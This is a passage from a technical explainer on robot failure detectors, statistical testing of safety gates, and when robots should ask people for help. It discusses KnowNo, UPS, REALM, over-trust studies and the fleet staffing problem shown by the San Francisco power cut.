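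Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, such as folding a rope and pushing a chair, with changes to the objects or starting positions. In its best setting, it detected 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum task time, but it also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. If a policy fails in one run out of ten, only about 22% of alarms would come from failing runs. The researchers also chose the window length and threshold type that scored best across these same tasks, so FIPER may perform worse on new ones.

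FIPER's guarantee, like that of the latent safety filter UNISafe, covers only false alarms under familiar conditions. Guaranteeing a limit on missed failures would require examples of failures. The guarantee also does not cover the type of threshold used in FIPER's best setting. With a type it does cover, false alarms fell to 16% and detections to 72%, and the average detection came after 47% of the maximum time. The false-alarm rate was still above the intended maximum of 1–10%, probably because some successful runs took place in changed conditions.

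*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors only the robot's actions. It measures how much each new action plan differs from the previous one and how large the commanded movements are. A small network uses these measurements, the elapsed time and a description of the task to estimate the probability of failure. Unlike FIPER, ActProbe is trained on both failed and successful runs.

The main test was in simulation and used only the first quarter of each run. On tasks absent from the training data, ActProbe gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 74% of the time on average, compared with 65% for one version of SAFE, an earlier detector that reads the policy's internal features. On tasks that were in the training data, ActProbe did worse than at least one version of SAFE in two of five settings. ActProbe has no camera input of its own, so it would probably miss a policy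 that drives smoothly and confidently towards a glass door.

Neither detection time shows how much warning the robot gets, because both are measured from the start of the run rather than back from the moment of harm. An alarm at 30% of the maximum time could come ten seconds before a robot drops a cup or one second after.

### Testing a gate

For position estimates, engineers can test a gate with a Stanford diagram. It plots the true error against the protection level at each moment of a test, which requires an external measurement of the true position. For the robot at the doorway, with an alert limit of 0.3 m, the possible results are:

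| True error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.20 m | The robot correctly continues |
| 0.25 m | 0.20 m | The bound is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
| 0.40 m | 0.20 m | The robot continues when it should not |
| 0.10 m | 0.50 m | The robot stops needlessly |
| 0.40 m | 0.50 m | The robot correctly stops |

The third case is dangerous, and Reid and colleagues call it hazardous misleading information. A gate that always reports a very large protection level would never produce this case, but it would stop the robot needlessly, so a test also has to count needless stops.

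Comparing costs can show which compromise is best. The next table applies FIPER's measured rates to 1,000 runs of a policy that fails 10% of the time. It assumes that each alarm costs 10 and prevents any failure that would have followed, and that each missed failure costs either 100 or 10,000.

| Setting | Failures caught | Successes interrupted | Total if a failure costs 100 | Total if a failure costs 10,000 |
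|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Both signals, threshold with a guarantee | 72% | 16% | 4,960 | 282,160 |
| Both signals, best setting | 91% | 35% | 4,960 | 94,060 |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 6,760 | 76,060 |
| Either signal, time-varying threshold | 100% | 95% | 9,550 | 9,550 |
| Never run the policy | 100% | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

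When a failure carries a penalty of 100, the detector roughly halves the total penalty. When the penalty is 10,000, only a setting that interrupts almost every run does better than never running the policy, and that result depends on a detection rate rounded to 100%. A detector of this quality is therefore useful when failures are minor, such as a dropped sponge, but it cannot make an unreliable policy safe for dangerous tasks.

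A test also needs enough trials. If a gate fails in a share $p$ of dangerous situations, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$ this falls to 5% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed to about 4,700. The trials have to be situations in which the gate should intervene, so uneventful drives down a corridor would not count. Engineers can create such situations by blocking a camera or adding an error to recorded measurements, but the result applies only to the kinds of fault they tried.

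Driving alone cannot demonstrate the much lower failure rates of the road standard. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per 100 million hours would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. Engineers can instead test separate layers of protection. If two layers fail independently and each misses 1 dangerous situation in 1,000, both will miss only 1 in a million. A fault common to both layers would raise this rate, as with the two cameras that shared a calibration file. If the fault defeats both layers in 1 situation in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 trials would not reveal it.

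## When should a robot ask a person, and how much does that help?

Liu and colleagues want a robot to ask a person for confirmation when its uncertainty is high, as well as plan cautiously and sense more. Asking helps only if the person knows something the robot does not and answers correctly and in time. KnowNo, the best-known method for deciding when to ask, assumes that people answer correctly and does not account for how long they take.

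### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then receives the five options as a lettered multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

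With invented scores and a threshold of 0.15, the result might look like this:

| Option | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | "Put the bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Plastic bowl in the sink | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Metal bowl in the sink | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.06 |
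| What the robot does | Acts | Asks which bowl |

The engineers set the threshold by conformal prediction, using 400 scenarios in which they know the right action. A threshold set for 85% would reach that target only on average over possible calibration sets, so to be 99% sure of reaching it with this one set, they have to set the threshold for about 89%. For tasks with several steps, they score each calibration run by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

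They tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023:

| Test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |
| Arm sorting toy food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |

The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%, because it sometimes failed to carry it out. It asked for help in 67 of every 100 trials and completed 25 more tasks than when it never asked, or about 2.7 requests for each extra success.

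These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since current models should need to ask fewer questions. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, KnowNo with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to favour certain answer letters, still found the right plan 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases. Calibration kept the success rate up, while the weaker model took more of people's time.

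The guarantee also assumes that people always answer correctly. If they answered one question in ten incorrectly, the share of correct plans in the kitchen would fall by about 6 percentage points, to 81%, which is below the target.

### Unnecessary questions

A robot can reach its target success rate and still ask at the wrong times. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) therefore counts how often a robot asks about a clear instruction, and how often it acts without asking when it is wrong or should have been unsure. In the paper's method, a language model receives the right answers to each of 400 earlier tasks and writes an explanation of why they are right. When a new instruction arrives, the model retrieves the three most similar explanations and reasons from them to judge the options.

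The comparison with KnowNo used GPT-4 Turbo, a target of 85%, and household tasks that included safety hazards. The last column shows a version without conformal prediction, which uses the model's own list of valid options.

| | KnowNo | Explanations with conformal prediction | Explanations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action among the options kept | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Robot asked | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
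| Asked although the instruction was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Wrong or overconfident when it did not ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Kept exactly the valid options | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

KnowNo asked questions about half of the clear instructions, yet more than a third of its decisions not to ask were mistaken. The explanations lowered both figures. The version with no statistical guarantee did best on all these measures except the overall rate of asking. A lower rate of asking is not always better, because some instructions need a question. Liang and colleagues present this as a trade-off between having a guarantee and avoiding needless questions.

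How many questions are too many depends on how much of a burden each one is. *PACT* (2026) proposes a score that divides the success rate by one plus the number of questions per task. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen test, KnowNo had a success rate of 0.76 and asked for help 0.67 times per task. Counting each request as one question, it would score 0.76 / 1.67 = 0.46, while a robot that never asked would score 0.51. By this measure, the questions would have been worth asking only if they had raised the success rate above 85%. That threshold may be reasonable when a failure means fetching the wrong drink, but not when it means putting a metal bowl in a microwave.

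Engineers cannot rely on a language model to ask when it is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on ambiguous instructions about which piece to use. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns with images, but the newer GPT-5.5 did so in only 6.2%. All three models asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but the link was too weak to trigger a question reliably.

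### Ambiguous instructions and incapable robots

A robot may be unsure what a person wants, or it may know but be unable to do it. KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out any action it chooses, so it covers only the first case. Liang and colleagues warn that their method does not distinguish between types of uncertainty either.

The two cases can also look the same in the combined uncertainty score of Yin and colleagues. Without its term for unfamiliar tasks, the score is $1 - (1 - 0.6A)\,p$, where $A$ is 1 for an ambiguous instruction and 0 for a clear one, and $p$ is the expected success rate. An ambiguous instruction for an easy task ($p = 0.9$) gives 0.64. So does a clear instruction for a task that the robot completes only 36% of the time. Asking "which one?" would help only in the first case. The combined score still predicts failure better than KnowNo's confidence does. Its rank correlation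 with actual outcomes was 0.45 in kitchen tasks and 0.64 in tabletop tasks, compared with 0.34 and 0.30 for KnowNo. But Yin and colleagues did not calibrate it to real success rates, and it needs training on the kind of task the robot will do.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, keep the two cases apart. Their system, UPS, samples ten possible action sequences from the robot's policy, and a world model predicts what each would lead to. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, and another model judges which of them match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction then selects a set of options:

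| Options left | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One action | Carries it out |
| More than one option | Asks the person what they meant |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks the person to take over, and learns from the correction |

One instruction was to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. If all ten samples put it in the right-hand hole, a model that only compares the samples will confidently approve that choice. UPS first lists the possible interpretations, including that the user might be left-handed, so it can detect that all ten samples may be wrong.

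In three tests, people controlled the robot 5–6% of the time with UPS, 16–27% with a method that calls for help when an ensemble of policies disagrees, and 6–20% when they watched and stepped in whenever they saw fit. These rates count each clarifying question as one time step, however long the person takes to answer, and exclude time spent watching, so they measure hands-on work rather than attention. The success rates come from 20 trials per condition, so a difference of 15 percentage points is only three trials.

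The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what would actually happen. If the world model predicts a clear path through a glass door, the set may contain a single high-confidence action, so the robot will not ask.

### Choosing the kind of help

Steering a robot by hand takes more effort than choosing between two options, so a robot can also choose how much help to request. Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, estimate how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of help and then apply a penalty for the effort. The value of a kind of help $m$ is

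$$V(m) = \lambda_m\,\frac{h_{\max}-h(m)}{h_{\max}-h_{\min}}$$

where $h(m)$ is the entropy of the robot's possible actions after the help, and $h_{\max}$ and $h_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible values. The factor $\lambda_m$ was 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice between two paths, 0.885 for a small correction and 0.862 for full manual control.

Suppose the robot might go to either of two bins and is otherwise sure of its movements. If offering a choice removes 95% of the removable uncertainty, for a value of 0.91, and manual control removes all of it, for a value of 0.86, the robot offers a choice. If its possible movements are spread over the whole table, a choice might remove only 40%, for a value of 0.38, so the robot asks the person to take over.

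Ten people tried this with an arm that picked up a part, fitted it into a holder and dropped it in a bin of the matching colour. They needed significantly less time and input than with a system that could only hand over full control, and seven of the ten preferred it. The robot had no camera, so only the person could see the part, the angle of the holder and the colour. The study therefore shows that the robot can choose a suitable kind of help when the person has the missing information, which Hagenow and Shah assume is always the case.

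In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used 134 simulated missions to train a tunnel-exploring robot to predict how well it would do alone and how useful a person's help would be. The robot uses these predictions to decide when to ask. They compared this learned rule with a simpler one, which asks for help when the robot has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. In tests with simulated and real users, the robot made fewer unnecessary requests and explored more efficiently with the learned rule, but it did not recover significantly faster.

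The paper's training reward gives 1 point for each step of progress and between 6 and 11 points when a person's help leads to progress. It penalizes useless requests but subtracts nothing for the person's time when the help works. This may not matter much for one operator with one robot, but a company with a thousand robots would need to account for that time.

### Questions a person can answer

A user knows which bowl they meant, but a remote worker who sees only the robot's camera image usually cannot tell whether the robot is 10 or 30 cm from a door frame. If the robot asks anyway and the worker guesses, the planner may treat the guess as a measurement. The useful request depends on what the robot does not know:

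| The robot is unsure | Who can answer | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Which bowl the user meant | The user | Show the bowls and ask |
| Whether a reflection is a glass door | Often a remote worker, if the image is clear | Show the whole image and ask |
| Whether it is 10 or 30 cm from the door frame | Someone standing nearby, roughly | Measure again, or ask that person to guide it |
| Whether something knocked its camera out of position | Someone who can inspect the camera | Stop using the camera and request a check |
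| Whether it can grip a wet plate | Probably nobody in advance | Leave the plate, or ask a person to move it |

The wording of the question matters too. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, choose questions by how much they would narrow down the possibilities and how easily people can answer them. Suppose four cups are equally likely to be the right one. A question that distinguishes all four gives 2 bits of information if people always answer correctly. But if it asks about subtle differences in shape and people are right only 70% of the time, with their errors spread evenly, it gives 0.64 bits. Asking whether the cup is red or blue, when there are two of each, gives 0.86 bits if people are right 98% of the time, so this easier question is better even though it leaves two cups.

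*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) points out that people also differ in what they know about the scene and the robot's controls. The request "Free my left wheel" may be enough for someone beside the robot, while a remote worker would need a picture and a list of the movements the robot can still make.

### What a request should show

For the warehouse robot that is about to lift a box onto the top shelf, a good request might look like this (the details are invented):

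| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the back corner of the top shelf clear? |
| Possible answers | Clear, occupied, cannot tell |
| Evidence | Image of the left half from 0.4 s ago, image of the right half from 22 minutes ago, no image of the corner |
| Other sources | A work order from 09:12 lists the rack as empty |
| Time left | 60 s |
| Without an answer | The robot keeps the box low and moves to the waiting bay |

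The worker can see from the age and source of each image that nobody has looked at the corner, which a current-looking picture of the shelf would hide. The worker can also answer "Cannot tell" instead of guessing. A worker with several requests can use the time limit and the default to decide which to answer first.

The request should probably not highlight the robot's preferred answer, because the worker may accept it without checking. Suppose the robot wrongly believes the shelf is clear in 5% of cases. If the worker always examines the evidence and misses one in ten of these errors, the remaining error rate is 0.5%. If the worker accepts the robot's suggestion without looking 80% of the time, the error rate is 4.1%, only slightly lower than without confirmation.

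### Over-trust and takeover time

People can trust a robot even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers through a building, then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants then followed the robot's directions, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. The sample is small, and following a robot out of a building differs from checking its plan on a screen. Still, the result is a reason to test a person's approval before counting it as an independent check.

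A person also needs time to understand the situation. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds. At its usual speed, the delivery robot would travel 39 m in 26 seconds. It should therefore slow down or stop before it asks. It should never rely on a person to prevent an imminent collision, since even the operator in the Tempe crash, who was sitting in the car, did not react in time.

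In Jiang and colleagues' study with a physical robot, participants found it hard to divide their attention between the robot and another task, even though the learned rule interrupted them less often.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights in much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic. A few days later, Waymo explained why in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is right. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. However, the power cut caused a sudden rise in requests, which created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

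Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively, which in effect meant making fewer requests.

The arithmetic of staffing shows why. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. (These numbers are illustrative and are not Waymo's.)

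| | Normal hour | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per vehicle | 1 | 20 |
| Requests in total | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours of work | 8.3 | 166.7 |
| Workers busy on average | About 8 | About 167 |

Even in a normal hour, eight workers are not enough, because requests arrive at random. With nine workers, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 34 seconds. With 12, the wait falls to between one and two seconds, so a company might reasonably employ 12.

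When the lights go out, those 12 can answer 24 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 vehicles gets an answer only about once every 42 minutes. If a vehicle can drive for three minutes before it has to ask again, it spends most of the other 39 standing still. About 70 vehicles are moving at any moment.

The queueing formula assumes that requests are independent, but a power cut raises every vehicle's uncertainty at the same time. An attacker who can trigger requests could have a similar effect. Keeping 167 workers ready for a rare event would be expensive, and they would still be too few if requests took longer than usual.

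When many vehicles ask for help for the same reason, one answer can serve them all. One worker could confirm that the traffic lights are out across a district, and every vehicle there could use that information. This would remove most of the queue, but a wrong answer would affect every vehicle at once. Each vehicle would still have to check with its own sensors that the junction is clear.

### When nobody answers

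A robot that asks for help needs a default action it can carry out alone if nobody answers. It should never treat silence as permission, because a worker may be busy or the connection may have failed. It should also choose the default before it asks, while it still has enough space, time and battery to carry it out. A car should ask before it enters a junction, while it can still pull over, and a warehouse robot should ask before it lifts the box.

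The right default depends on the situation. A kitchen robot can leave both bowls on the counter. A delivery robot can move to the side of the corridor if it is sure enough of its position. A car at a dark traffic light can treat it as a four-way stop if its sensors give it a clear view, and otherwise park short of the junction.

Engineers also have to check what happens if every robot uses its default action at once. One car stopped in its lane is a nuisance, but hundreds could block ambulances. Testing a single vehicle would not reveal this problem, so the company would have to simulate the whole fleet with no workers available.

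Answers should expire as well. If a car sends a picture of a junction and a worker confirms 40 minutes later that it is clear, the car should discard the answer and look again. A parked car that needs a worker's permission to set off adds another request to the same queue, so the default should include a condition under which the car can continue on its own, such as the traffic light coming back on.
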